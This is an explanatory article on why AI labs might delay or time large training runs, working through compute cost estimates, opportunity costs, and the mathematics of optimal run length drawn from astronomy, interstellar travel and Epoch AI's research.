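# Why AI labs may time large training runs instead of training continuously

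## What does a large training run use up?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build their most capable AI models in training runs, long computations in which thousands of specialised chips adjust the billions of numbers inside a model until it performs well. A large run lasts for months and costs on the order of one hundred million dollars, sometimes several times that. Once it has begun, the developer can change little about the design, the data or the chips. Over time, chips provide more computation for the same money, and researchers find methods that reach the same capability with less computation. A run that starts later can therefore sometimes overtake one that starts today, which gives developers a reason to time their runs. The strength of that reason depends partly on what a run uses up.

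### From base model to product

Most of the computation has traditionally gone into pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict very large amounts of text and other data. This produces a base model, which can continue a document plausibly but makes a poor assistant. Labs then put it through post-training, which uses worked examples and reinforcement learning, a method that rewards outputs that score well on some test. Between the two stages, a lab may add mid-training on newer or more carefully selected data. Throughout, the training software saves checkpoints, which are complete copies of the model's state, so that the run can resume after a hardware failure or branch off in a new direction.

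Because of that branching, one base model can yield many releases, so a new product name is weak evidence that a lab has pretrained a new model. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry's spending and computing power, presumes that OpenAI built its first "reasoning" models, o1 to o3, on GPT-4o and its smaller sibling, adding between 1% and 30% of the compute that the base had needed. More recently, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, which are two variants of the same underlying model, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Anthropic offers Mythos only to organisations it has vetted.

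The final training run is the run that produces a released model. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) include both pretraining and post-training in this run. If a lab releases both a base model and a fine-tuned version of it, they count the base model only once. They exclude earlier experiments and smaller test runs, which use most of a lab's research compute.

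Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that pretraining used roughly 100 times as much compute as post-training in most language models before about September 2024. Researchers then found effective ways to scale up reinforcement learning in post-training. In Epoch's illustration, a lab that had been spending $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could use the new methods to get the same result with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. Labs responded by spending more on post-training. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* describes this as the most striking number of the release. The shift matters for timing because a lab can repeat post-training on an existing base model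 without repeating pretraining.

### The cost equation

Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on a chip. Denain and Wu convert FLOP to dollars like this:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is the number of operations per second that the chip can theoretically perform. Utilisation is the share of that speed the run achieves, which is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Multiplying peak speed by utilisation and by the 3,600 seconds in an hour gives the number of operations one chip performs in an hour. Dividing the run's total FLOP by that number gives chip-hours.

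A training run of 5×10^25 FLOP would take about 40 million chip-hours on H100s, the Nvidia chips that many labs used for training in 2024 and 2025. An H100 has a peak speed of 9.89×10^14 FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so at 35% utilisation it performs about 1.25×10^18 operations an hour. At $2.50 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $100 million. It would take about 2,000 hours, or 12 weeks, on 20,000 chips. On 40,000 chips it would take six weeks and cost the same, provided that utilisation stayed at 35% on the larger cluster.

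The inputs are uncertain. Denain and Wu let utilisation range from 15% to 35% for pretraining, and the price from $1.50 to $3.00, so the estimated cost of the same run ranges from $60 million to $280 million. For reinforcement learning they assume utilisation of at most 20%, because the model spends much of that stage generating answers, which keeps the chips less busy, so a FLOP of post-training costs more than a FLOP of pretraining.

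The price has also been rising. One-year contracts for an H100 rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). In the autumn, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz said the price had risen 35% since January, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. So $2.50 an hour is a fair 2026 price for a new contract, though a lab that signed a long contract when prices were lower pays less.

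A large training run mostly uses up time on chips. Epoch AI estimated the cost of training Grok 4 in two ways. Multiplying 246 million H100-hours by rental prices, which cover the chips, the building and the electricity, gave $490 million, and so did adding the wear on purchased hardware to the power bill. The run used about 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, which would cost between $25 million and $62 million at Epoch's assumed 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. Nearly all the rest of the cost was hardware. Generating the power and cooling the machines also took about 750 million litres of water. An earlier Epoch AI study, from 2024, included researchers' pay and found that hardware made up 47–67% of the cost of developing a model, staff 29–49% and energy 2–6%.

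### Is one hundred million dollars typical?

The table compares published cost estimates for four models with the equation's results for the same FLOP, using the worked example's 35% and $2.50. The FLOP figures all come from Epoch AI, with Grok 4's taken from a later summary.

| Model | Estimated FLOP | Published cost estimate | Equation, on H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1×10^25 | $78–100 million or more | $42 million |
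| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 3.6×10^25 | "a few $10M's" | $72 million |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | 6.4×10^25 | somewhat under $500 million | $130 million |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5×10^26 | $490 million | $1.0 billion |

The GPT-4 range comes from the news site AlgeriaTech, which also quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, putting the cost at "more than $100 million". The Claude figure comes from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. The mismatch between the last two rows needs explaining.

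For GPT-4.5 the FLOP figure is the weak part. Epoch inferred it from the model's scores on standard tests, a method that misses by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch tries it on models whose compute is known. For its estimate of OpenAI's 2024 spending it preferred to start from the hardware: 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. The middle of those ranges works out at roughly 185 million chip-hours and $390 million. (The $200 million in Epoch's post-training illustration is a round number, and a footnote to it places GPT-4.5 only slightly below Grok 4's cost of around $500 million.)

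For Grok 4, by contrast, performing 5×10^26 FLOP in 246 million chip-hours would require a utilisation of about 57%, far above what Denain and Wu assume. xAI may have done part of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, or one of the two numbers may be off. Epoch warns that both rest on often vague public statements from xAI. Anyone outside the labs can estimate these figures only to within about a factor of two.

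OpenAI trained GPT-4 on an older generation of chips, and the same computation on H100s would cost perhaps half as much. Some of that gap surely comes from how the costs are counted, but some is money a lab saves by starting later.

No comparably sound figure exists for the flagship models of late 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing the size, training data and training time of several of their largest models. In September 2026, the largest training run that Epoch could document was still Grok 4, which was by then more than a year old. Poleg's running chart of Epoch's data, in *The price of the frontier*, shows that by July 2026 the record cost had risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4 but was still in the hundreds of millions of dollars. The 2024 Epoch study found that the cost of the largest runs was growing 2.4-fold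 a year, a rate that would take it past $1 billion by 2027. Nothing published confirms that the newest runs are on that path, though it would be surprising if they cost less than Grok 4.

The worked example's cost of $100 million is therefore low for a flagship model and about right for a mid-sized model from the past two or three years. It is also small next to what the leading labs now spend. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, or about $100 million a day.

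### What else the chips could have done

Postponing a training run does not necessarily save a lab the rent on its chips. Labs secure much of their capacity years ahead, often on four- or five-year contracts according to SemiAnalysis, and they owe the money whether or not they are training. A better measure of what a run uses up is its opportunity cost, which is the value of the best other use of the same chips.

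The most obvious other use for a training run's chips is serving customers. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic called its compute "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and said customer demand exceeds what it has available. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. At most 27% of that went to serving paying customers, and at most another $640 million, or about 7%, went to free access to Claude. The $2.38 billion booked as the cost of serving customers supported $16.29 billion of revenue, or nearly $7 for each dollar. At that average, moving $100 million of chip time from training to serving would bring in almost $700 million.

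That number is too high because it is an average. The next customer is probably worth less than the existing ones, sales partners take a cut, and the revenue exists only because earlier training runs produced models that people pay for. Dividing revenue by all of Anthropic's compute, including research, gives a lower figure of $2.08 per dollar for the second quarter. Even so, with customers waiting, a large run probably costs Anthropic more in lost sales than in rent. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who says that Anthropic schedules training around the hours of peak customer use, which is consistent with this trade-off. Anthropic's position is not unusual. A May 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI scaling* suggests that demand for model output across the industry is growing much faster than the capacity to supply it.

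The chips could also run experiments that may improve the recipe for the next model, or the lab could rent them out. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, rents computing capacity to Anthropic, a direct competitor.

How much other work a training run displaces depends on how many chips the lab has. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts OpenAI's total at the equivalent of about 384,000 H100s at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million a year later. The cluster that trained GPT-4.5 would have been between a tenth and a quarter of the 2024 total. The 20,000 chips in the worked example are about 1% of the 2025 total. A lab with that much hardware can do a run of that size without giving up much other work, so timing matters mainly for flagship runs.

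A delayed run still has an opportunity cost, because it will occupy chips that could do other work. The size of that cost depends on what the chips are worth at the time. By waiting, the lab can hope to need fewer chip-hours or to get a better model from the same number.

### Three policies

A lab that has the chips and a workable recipe can do one of three things.

If a lab starts a large training run now, it fixes the model's design and training data and commits its chips for the length of the run. At the end, it has a new base model built with the methods available when the run began.

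A lab can delay a large training run, use its chips to serve customers or run experiments for some months, and then start a fresh run with whatever hardware and methods have become available. One reason to wait, which Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas gave in a podcast remark cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, is that a lab wants to be sure it has the algorithm right before it uses a large amount of compute. Labs also move their start dates for other reasons. *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) reported that Anthropic had disclosed delaying the training of a powerful new model over security concerns.

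A lab can instead keep training one model. It resumes from the latest checkpoint, adds new data as they arrive, moves the work to newer chips when it gets them, adopts new methods that are compatible with the existing model, and releases a version from time to time. Most labs already do this on a small scale through mid-training. Doing it fully would mean no longer pretraining models from scratch.

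Comparing the policies fairly means measuring how good a model each one has produced by the same date, and how many chip-hours it has taken from other work.

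## When does starting later mean finishing sooner?

The simplest way to compare starting now with starting later is to see which finishes the same job first. Astronomers faced this choice before AI labs did, because some of their calculations ran for months or years while computers kept getting cheaper. In December 1999, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues analyzed it in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*. They imagined a researcher with a fixed budget who can buy a computer today or "slack" for a while and then buy a faster one. The paper is partly a joke, but its mathematics is sound and applies to training runs with little change.

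### A fixed amount of work

Suppose a job would take N years on the hardware that a given budget buys today, and that the speed the budget buys grows at a continuous rate of g per year. This growth rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly multiplier, so if speed doubles every year, g is ln 2, or about 0.69. After a wait of s years, the new machine is e^(gs) times as fast as today's, and the job takes N·e^(−gs) years. Counting from today, the job finishes after

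T(s) = s + N·e^(−gs)

Every day of waiting adds a day to the first term. It also shortens the second term, but by less and less, because each new improvement applies to a run that earlier improvements have already shortened. The finish comes earliest where the two effects balance. Setting the derivative of T to zero gives the best wait, s*:

1 − gN·e^(−gs) = 0, so s* = ln(gN) / g

The logarithm is positive only when gN is greater than 1, so waiting leads to an earlier finish only if N exceeds 1/g. Waiting one day shortens the run by about gN days. If gN is 0.5, the run starts a day later but is only about half a day shorter, so it finishes about half a day later. Each additional day of waiting shortens the run by slightly less than the one before, so a longer wait doesn't help either.

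Substituting s* into the formula gives a run that lasts exactly 1/g, however large the original job was. A researcher whose job would take longer than that if started now should wait until progress has cut it to 1/g, and then start. The total time, including the wait, is (1 + ln(gN)) / g.

Gottbrath and colleagues used the version of Moore's law in which the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. That makes g about 0.46 and the threshold 26 months. Their main example is a job that would take 41.2 months on current machines. After a year's wait, the researcher buys a computer about 1.6 times as fast and finishes in another 26 months. The total is 38 months, which saves 3.25. Waiting too long throws the gain away: with a 40-month job, someone who waits 25 months finishes at about the same time as someone who started at once. (The paper also reads off a graph that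 a ten-month wait would finish the 40-month job five months early. Its own formula gives a little under three.)

The same equation applies to any fixed distance that people can cover faster each year. Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, applies it to space probes, where the worry is that a later, faster probe will overtake one that is already on its way. Heller fitted a growth rate to the speeds of vehicles from an 1804 steam locomotive to Voyager 1 and found that speeds doubled every 15 years. At that rate, a probe that would take 100 years at today's speed should wait 33 years and would arrive 55 years from now, while one that would take less than 21.6 years should leave immediately. An earlier paper by Kennedy assumed that speeds grow by 1.4% a year, against Heller's 4.72%, which would put the threshold at about 72 years. The formula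 therefore needs an accurate growth rate, since a probe facing a 50-year voyage should wait at Heller's rate but leave immediately at Kennedy's.

### Racing a group that waits

Frenkel (2012), in *Simulations*, a survey of how molecular simulations go wrong, describes a race between a group that starts a large calculation on the most powerful computer available and competitors who wait for a faster one. Frenkel assumes that computing power grows by a factor of e every 2.17 years, the same 26 months as before. The group that starts first wins if the calculation takes less than 2.17 years, but a competitor who waits the right length of time will win if it takes longer. For a five-year calculation, the best wait is 1.8 years, and the competitor finishes after just under four years, a year ahead of the group that started first. Frenkel advises against buying a computer for a calculation that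 will take several years.

Below the threshold, jobs of the same size finish in the order they start, as Gottbrath and colleagues also noticed. A group with a short job therefore won't be overtaken by a rival that starts later, if both can buy the same machines and use the same methods. A rival with more money or a better algorithm can still overtake it, but would finish even sooner by starting at once.

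Frenkel's calculation leaves out two things that matter a good deal for AI. It assumes that the first group never upgrades its computer, which he calls somewhat unrealistic. It also counts "wall clock" time, meaning time on the calendar, rather than the total hours used across all the processors.

### The threshold for AI training

For a training run, the fixed job is to reach a given level of capability. Two kinds of progress shorten it. Chips deliver more computation per dollar, by a factor of about 1.35 a year in Epoch AI's estimate, and better methods reduce the computation needed, by a factor of about 3 a year. The factors multiply, so their logarithms add:

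g = ln 1.35 + ln 3 = 0.30 + 1.10 = 1.40

The threshold, 1/g, is then 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI gives the same figure for the longest sensible training run. That figure comes from a related problem with a fixed deadline, which also has 1/g as its answer. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) works out that problem. The table applies the formula to jobs of different lengths.

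| Length if started today | Best wait | Finished after | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | none | 3 months | none |
| 6 months | none | 6 months | none |
| 9 months | 0.4 months | 9.0 months | 7 hours |
| 12 months | 2.9 months | 11.5 months | 0.5 months |
| 18 months | 6.4 months | 14.9 months | 3.1 months |
| 24 months | 8.8 months | 17.4 months | 6.6 months |

Jobs just above the threshold gain little from a delayed start. A lab with a 12-month job would have to wait almost three months to finish about two weeks sooner. The inputs are so uncertain that a gain this small doesn't justify changing a schedule. The gain is worth planning around only for jobs of a year and a half or more.

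Large training runs are much shorter than that. Epoch AI lists 89 days for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, 90 for xAI's Grok 3, 95 for GPT-4 and 100 for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Smaller developers can be quicker. The American start-up Arcee AI trained the base model for its 2026 reasoning model in 33 days, according to The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital*. Only two runs in Epoch's list of notable models, which goes back to 2010, lasted longer than 8.6 months. Both produced game-playing systems, OpenAI Five and DreamerV3.

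For a three-month run, gN is 0.35, so a lab that waits a month shortens the run by about ten days and finishes about 20 days later than if it had started immediately. If it waits three months, the run takes 2.1 months instead of 3, but the model is ready 5.1 months from now instead of 3.

That delay does save money. At the same rate of spending, a run that is 30% shorter costs 30% less, so a $100 million run would cost about $70 million. A lab that cares mainly about cost might accept the later finish date, and a lab with other urgent work for its chips has a further reason to. But at this length, the later run doesn't overtake the earlier one, so neither lab finishes sooner.

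A lab facing a 12-month run can usually save more time by spreading it over more chips, at about the same cost, than by waiting. The astronomers didn't have this option because they had a fixed budget and one computer. Using four times as many chips would bring the finish forward by about nine months, while waiting would bring it forward by half a month. A lab may not have the extra chips, and very large clusters can lose efficiency, but this option helps explain why a company with hundreds of thousands of chips would seldom plan a run so long that, under the formula, a delay would help.

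### How fast would progress have to be?

Almost four-fifths of g comes from better methods, the less certain of the two rates and the harder to forecast. Frenkel remarks that someone running simulations in the 1960s could have used Moore's law to predict fairly well how large a system researchers would simulate 50 years later, but not which algorithms they would use. Epoch AI's range for methods is 2× to 6× a year, and its range for the threshold is 6.1 to 14.2 months.

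Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a newer and much higher estimate. Its rough best guess is 10× a year once post-training is included, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2× and 50×. At 10× a year, g is 2.60 and the threshold falls to 4.6 months. The 12-month job should then wait 4.4 months, and would finish three months sooner than if it started immediately.

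The three-month job should still start at once. Waiting would help only if methods improved more than about 40-fold a year. Even at 50×, the top of the range, the best wait would be four days, and the lab would finish less than three hours sooner. The conclusion for ordinary runs therefore holds for nearly all estimates of the rate of progress, though the one for year-long runs does not.

Relaxing Frenkel's assumption about upgrades makes waiting look worse. Epoch AI thinks developers can, with some engineering effort, add newly acquired chips in the middle of a run, but Sevilla and colleagues suggest the training recipe is more or less fixed once a run begins. If a lab could always move its run to the newest chips at no cost, it would benefit from better hardware without waiting, and better methods would be the only reason to delay. With methods improving 3× a year, the threshold would rise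 from 8.6 months to 10.9.

### Smooth progress and sudden jumps

These results all assume smooth progress, with each week bringing a small share of the year's improvement. Under that assumption, a lab that wants to finish sooner has no reason to postpone a run of ordinary length. It would need another reason to wait, such as a large improvement that it expects soon.

Jumps follow a simpler rule. If a machine or method that is m times as fast will become available after a wait of s, waiting for it pays when

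s < N × (1 − 1/m)

The right-hand side is the time the improvement takes off the run. A cryptographic puzzle from MIT led to a real race of this kind. In 1999 the cryptographer Ron Rivest published a problem that required about 80 trillion squarings. Each squaring started from the result of the one before, so adding more computers would not help. Rivest (2019), in *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle*, records that Bernard Fabrot solved it on 15 April 2019 after three years and three months of computation. A second team finished on 10 May, after only two months. According to MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT's 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*, Fabrot used an ordinary PC processor, while the second team ran a new squaring algorithm on a reprogrammable chip.

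The second team was about 20 times as fast, so it could have started up to 37 months after Fabrot and still won. It started nearly 38 months after him and lost by 25 days. If speeds had improved smoothly at the Moore's law rate, a team starting that late would have lost by much more. The best wait before a 39-month job would have been less than 11 months, and it would have brought the finish forward by about two and a half months. Most of the second team's speed advantage came from specialised hardware and a better algorithm, which it might have been able to develop earlier.

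Before a three-month training run, even a sudden jump in training speed is worth waiting for only if it comes soon. Doubling the speed saves six weeks, so the lab should wait only if the improvement will arrive in less than six weeks. A 35% improvement, about a year of progress in chips, would have to arrive within 24 days. New chips come out only every one to two years, according to *Empirical Evidence Against The Longest Training Run*, and most runs are too short to overlap with a release. People associated with EleutherAI, an open research group, told the paper's author that they and other researchers don't think much about delaying training to get better hardware.

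## How long should a run last when the deadline is fixed?

A lab may plan a training run around a release date rather than a set amount of computation. To get the best model by that date, it has to decide when to start training. Starting later gives the run better chips and methods but less time. Sevilla and colleagues worked out the best compromise in 2022, and Epoch AI still uses their result to forecast how long training runs will get.

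### Why the best length is 1/g

Suppose a lab has a fixed sum to spend on chips and a deadline T. It buys the chips at time S, starts the run the same day and trains until the deadline, so the run length L is T − S. If the speed that a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g, then chips from time S are e^(gS) times as fast as today's. The computation the lab gets by the deadline is speed multiplied by time, which is proportional to

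e^(gS) × L = e^(gT) × L·e^(−gL)

The factor e^(gT) depends only on the deadline, so the lab can't change it. What it can change is L·e^(−gL), where L is the benefit of a longer run and e^(−gL) is the penalty for using older chips. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best length:

e^(−gL) × (1 − gL) = 0, so L = 1/g

Starting a run of L days one day earlier lengthens it by a fraction 1/L but gives up a day of progress, which is worth a fraction g. The extra day is worth more than the lost progress until the run reaches 1/g days, so that is the best length. The astronomers reached the same length by fixing the amount of work and looking for the earliest finish.

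Better methods enter the formula in the same way as better chips, because they make each operation worth more. The lab should therefore maximise effective compute, which is FLOP multiplied by the gain from the methods available when the run began. If chips and methods improve at a combined rate of 1.40 per year, the best run length is 8.6 months. A lab whose deadline is six months away should start at once. With a year left, it should wait 3.4 months, which yields about 7% more effective compute than starting immediately. With two years left, it should wait more than 15 months, which yields more than twice as much as starting immediately.

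Few labs have a deadline that they can't move. Sevilla and colleagues reply that many labs start runs at different times, and that in any given quarter the new model trained with the most compute will come from the lab whose run was closest to the best length. The argument is fair if labs have similar budgets, but they don't, and a bigger cluster can easily make up for a badly chosen length.

### Rising budgets and better methods

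The original calculation used three growth rates, including one for chips and one for methods. Chip price-performance doubled every 2.46 years, so g for chips alone was 0.28. The compute needed to reach a given result had fallen 44-fold in seven years, so better methods added 0.54 to g. The 44-fold figure came from image recognition rather than language models, and Sevilla and colleagues called it the biggest uncertainty in their model.

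The third rate was for budgets. The compute in large training runs was doubling every 6.3 months, much faster than chips were improving, mostly because companies were spending more. Subtracting the growth rate for chips from the growth rate for compute leaves 1.03 for budgets, or a 2.8-fold increase each year. A lab that waits can therefore expect more money as well as better chips.

| What improves over time | Can the lab add chips during the run? | Best run length |
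|---|---|---|
| Chips | No | 3.6 years |
| Chips and methods | No | 1.2 years |
| Chips and budgets | No | 9.1 months |
| Chips, methods and budgets | No | 6.5 months |
| Chips and budgets | Yes | 3.6 years |
| Chips, methods and budgets | Yes | 10.2 months |

For the first four rows, the best length is 1 divided by the sum of the relevant rates. With all three, for example, the sum is 1.85 and the best length is 0.54 years. (Epoch AI originally published 2.5 months for this case, because of a mistake in the budget growth rate, and corrected it in June 2023. Parts of the article's text still have the old figure.)

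Waiting for a bigger budget differs from waiting for better chips and methods, because the later run does more only by costing more. A lab that expects its budget to triple next year could also train one model now and a larger one next year. The 6.5-month run is best for a lab that wants the largest possible model on a particular date and doesn't mind having no new model before then.

### Adding chips during the run

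In the last two rows of the table, a lab no longer has to do the whole run on the chips it started with. It can save a checkpoint and resume on a larger cluster. Epoch AI calls this "hardware swapping", though its equations describe a lab that keeps its original chips and adds more as new money arrives.

If methods don't improve, rising budgets no longer affect how long a run should last. A lab that starts early can still spend next year's money when it arrives, so it gains nothing by waiting for it. The only remaining reason to wait is that the money it already has would buy better chips later, so the best length goes back to 3.6 years.

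Until recently the published cases did not include one with all three kinds of growth and chips added along the way. Epoch AI published it in May 2026, crediting Sebastian DeLorenzo with developing it. The lab can add chips during the run but has to keep the training recipe it started with. Writing h, m and b for the growth rates of hardware, methods and budgets, and k for h + b, the best length satisfies

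hL × (1 + m/k) + (mb/k²) × (e^(kL) − 1) = 1

The equation has no simple formula for L, but a computer can solve it easily. It reduces to L = 1/h, the 3.6-year case, if m is zero, and to L = 1/(h + m), the 1.2-year case, if b is zero. With the 2022 rates, L is 10.2 months.

Rising budgets still shorten the best run, from 14.6 months to 10.2, even though the lab no longer has to wait for the money. Most of the chips in such a run arrive late, but they have to use the training recipe chosen at the start. The faster the budget grows, the more of the run's computation uses old methods, and the more the lab would gain by starting later.

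### Renting instead of buying

In all these cases, the full price of the chips counts toward a single run, as though the chips would be worthless afterward. Each additional month on the cluster is therefore free. A lab that rents chips by the hour pays for every month, so its calculation is very different.

The effective compute that an hour of chip time provides grows as e^(gS), so the latest hours provide the most. Per hour of chip time, a three-month run that ends on the deadline gets 1.9 times as much effective compute as an 8.6-month run. A one-month run gets even more, and the formula sets no minimum length. Sevilla and colleagues expected labs that rent chips to wait as long as possible and then train briefly on many more of them. They didn't pursue this case because it applies to runs that need only a small part of the capacity on the market, and they were interested in the largest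 runs.

There are practical limits to delaying and shortening a run. To finish the 12-week example run in one week, a lab would need 240,000 H100s instead of 20,000, and it would have to keep them just as busy. Each training step also starts from the result of the one before, so extra chips eventually stop helping. Rental prices can also rise while a lab waits. A lab that put off renting H100s in the winter of 2025–26 paid more for the same chips, though it may have had better methods to run on them.

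The leading labs fall between the two cases. Ending a run early frees their chips for other work, although it doesn't save them rent. Their best run length is therefore shorter than 1/g, by an amount that depends on what the other work is worth.

### What a shorter run gives up

A run of length L reaches a fraction gL·e^(1 − gL) of the maximum effective compute. The table shows this fraction for g = 1.40, along with the time each run spends on the cluster.

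| Run length | Share of maximum effective compute | Cluster time, relative to the best length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 28% | 12% |
| 3 months | 67% | 35% |
| 6 months | 94% | 70% |
| 8.6 months | 100% | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% | 140% |
| 18 months | 70% | 210% |
| 24 months | 46% | 280% |

The curve is very flat around its peak at 8.6 months. Any run between six months and a year gets within about 6% of the maximum effective compute, and that difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of the growth rates, so a lab has no reason to aim for exactly 8.6 months. One reason to prefer the short end of the range is that a six-month run gets as much effective compute as a 12-month run in half the cluster time.

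A three-month run gets two-thirds of the maximum effective compute for about a third of the cluster time. Doubling the run to six months would provide 41% more effective compute, but the lab could get the same gain by keeping the run at three months and using 41% more chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020. At that pace, a 41% increase takes about two and a half months.

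The faster methods improve, the shorter the best run. If they improve 10× a year, as in Epoch AI's newer estimate, the best length is 4.6 months, and a three-month run gets 92% of the maximum.

### Do labs choose run lengths this way?

The EleutherAI researchers' remarks about delaying training come from a study that checked the model against real training runs. A student did the study in spring 2023, in a mentorship programme with Epoch AI researchers. The student combined several of Epoch's datasets into a list of 746 runs but could use only 95, mainly because run lengths were missing. Developers that publish run lengths are probably more open than average, so these 95 runs may not be typical of runs at the companies that train the largest models.

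The longest of these runs, from 2019, took 4,320 hours, or six months. The student had used a newer estimate of progress in methods to calculate an upper limit of 5.4 months for the case where chips, methods and budgets all improve, and the six-month run exceeded it. No run in the sample exceeded the other limits, which ranged from about nine months to three and a half years. The sample didn't include the two longer game-playing runs, so it may have missed other extremes. We learn little from the limits that held, because almost any theory in which runs take a few months would have passed the same test.

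The study is more informative about how researchers choose chips. The average run used a chip that had come out 2.54 years earlier and provided roughly half as much speed per dollar as the best available. Researchers would mostly use recent chips if they timed their purchases to get the most computation per dollar. Even among the expensive runs, which used more than 10^20 FLOP, the average chip was three years old. The model also implies that longer runs should have less cost-effective chips than shorter runs from the same year, because they started earlier. The student found this pattern only in 2016, for which there were just four runs.

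Another of the study's findings deserves less weight. Longer runs got far more FLOP per dollar, and among the longer and larger runs, length accounted for about 85% of the variation. The student took this to mean that researchers weren't trying to maximise FLOP per dollar, since they could have got more by training for longer. But the student calculated FLOP per dollar by multiplying the chip's speed per dollar by the length of the run. Run lengths differed by several orders of magnitude, so a strong correlation was almost guaranteed however researchers made their decisions. The student conceded that the result was "not really surprising".

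The student also wrote to many AI researchers. Many didn't reply or said they couldn't discuss the matter, and most of the useful answers came from EleutherAI's online community. Respondents there said that progress in hardware and software is too hard to predict for anyone to plan a run around it, and that runs sometimes take longer because researchers switch to a new method partway through. They also claimed that OpenAI changed hardware in the middle of training GPT-4, which made that run longer than planned. If so, OpenAI didn't foresee the new hardware and didn't restart the run when it arrived.

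The student was more than 95% confident that the model didn't describe how researchers had chosen run lengths, and 85% confident that it wouldn't in future. The upper limits still seemed plausible. As a rough alternative, the student suggested that runs would stay below about six months until 2030, partly because the length of each year's longest run had grown only slowly.

Jaime Sevilla later defended the model as an upper bound. As he understood it, developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. He still expected a limit of about a year to hold as long as chips and methods kept improving at recent rates.

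The two positions are compatible. A lab that cares about finishing early as well as about effective compute will choose a run shorter than 1/g, so 1/g can be a valid limit even if nobody calculates it. But the limit is soft. A lab with a special reason to train for a year would lose only 6% of its effective compute, so the formula alone can't explain why nobody trains language models for that long. Most of the reason must be drawbacks that the formula leaves out, such as occupying the cluster and releasing late.

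### When would runs reach the limit?

Training runs have become longer over the past decade. Sevilla estimated that runs for notable models lengthened by about 30% a year, which would turn the 90-day runs of 2024 into nine-month runs by 2030. Epoch AI separately found that since 2018, run length has grown 1.53× a year, the number of chips 1.69× and the speed of each chip 1.41×. Longer runs therefore contributed about a third of the growth in training compute on a logarithmic scale.

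Emberson and Edelman (2025), in *Frontier training runs will likely stop getting longer by around 2027*, compared this trend with an updated limit of 8.6 months. They found that run length grew 1.4× a year (90% confidence interval 1.3× to 1.5×) across 38 language models released after 2020, each among the five largest by training compute when it came out. At that rate, run length would reach the limit in May 2027, with a range of August 2025 to September 2029 because both the trend and the limit are uncertain.

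Epoch AI now estimates that chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49× a year since 2023, compared with the 1.35× that Emberson and Edelman used. The newer figure would lower the limit to 8.0 months and move the crossing two or three months earlier.

Rising budgets make more difference. Epoch AI left them out of its 2025 update because developers can add chips partway through a run, but the case it published in May 2026 shows that budgets still matter. Epoch AI estimates that training costs are rising 3.5× a year, partly because runs are getting longer. If budgets grow 2.5× to 3.5× a year and chips and methods improve at their 2025 rates, the new equation gives a limit of six to seven months. If run length grew 1.4× a year, runs would have reached that limit in the summer of 2026.

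If runs stop getting longer, training compute will grow more slowly unless labs add chips faster. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that the compute used to train frontier models grew 4.8× a year, but would have grown 3.2× a year if every run on the same clusters had lasted exactly one year. Over three years, the first rate multiplies compute by about 110 and the second by about 33.

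Labs could make up the difference by building larger clusters or by spreading a run across several sites, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. But they can't do so indefinitely. If the computing power used in frontier training runs grows faster than the world's supply of AI chips, those runs will take a larger share of the supply every year until they use all of it.

### Run lengths in 2026

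If the trend that Emberson and Edelman measured had continued, a frontier model released in December 2026 would have taken about seven and a half months to train. No public evidence suggests that any took that long. The largest labs no longer publish training times, so such a long run could have gone unreported, but there are also reasons to doubt the trend.

The best-known flagship training runs haven't gotten longer since GPT-4. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and Grok 3 almost two years later, but both took about three months to train, as did Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Llama 3.1-405B in between. If training time had grown 1.4× a year from GPT-4 onward, Grok 3 would have taken about six months. Four models are too few to overturn a trend based on 38, but they suggest that much of the lengthening happened before GPT-4.

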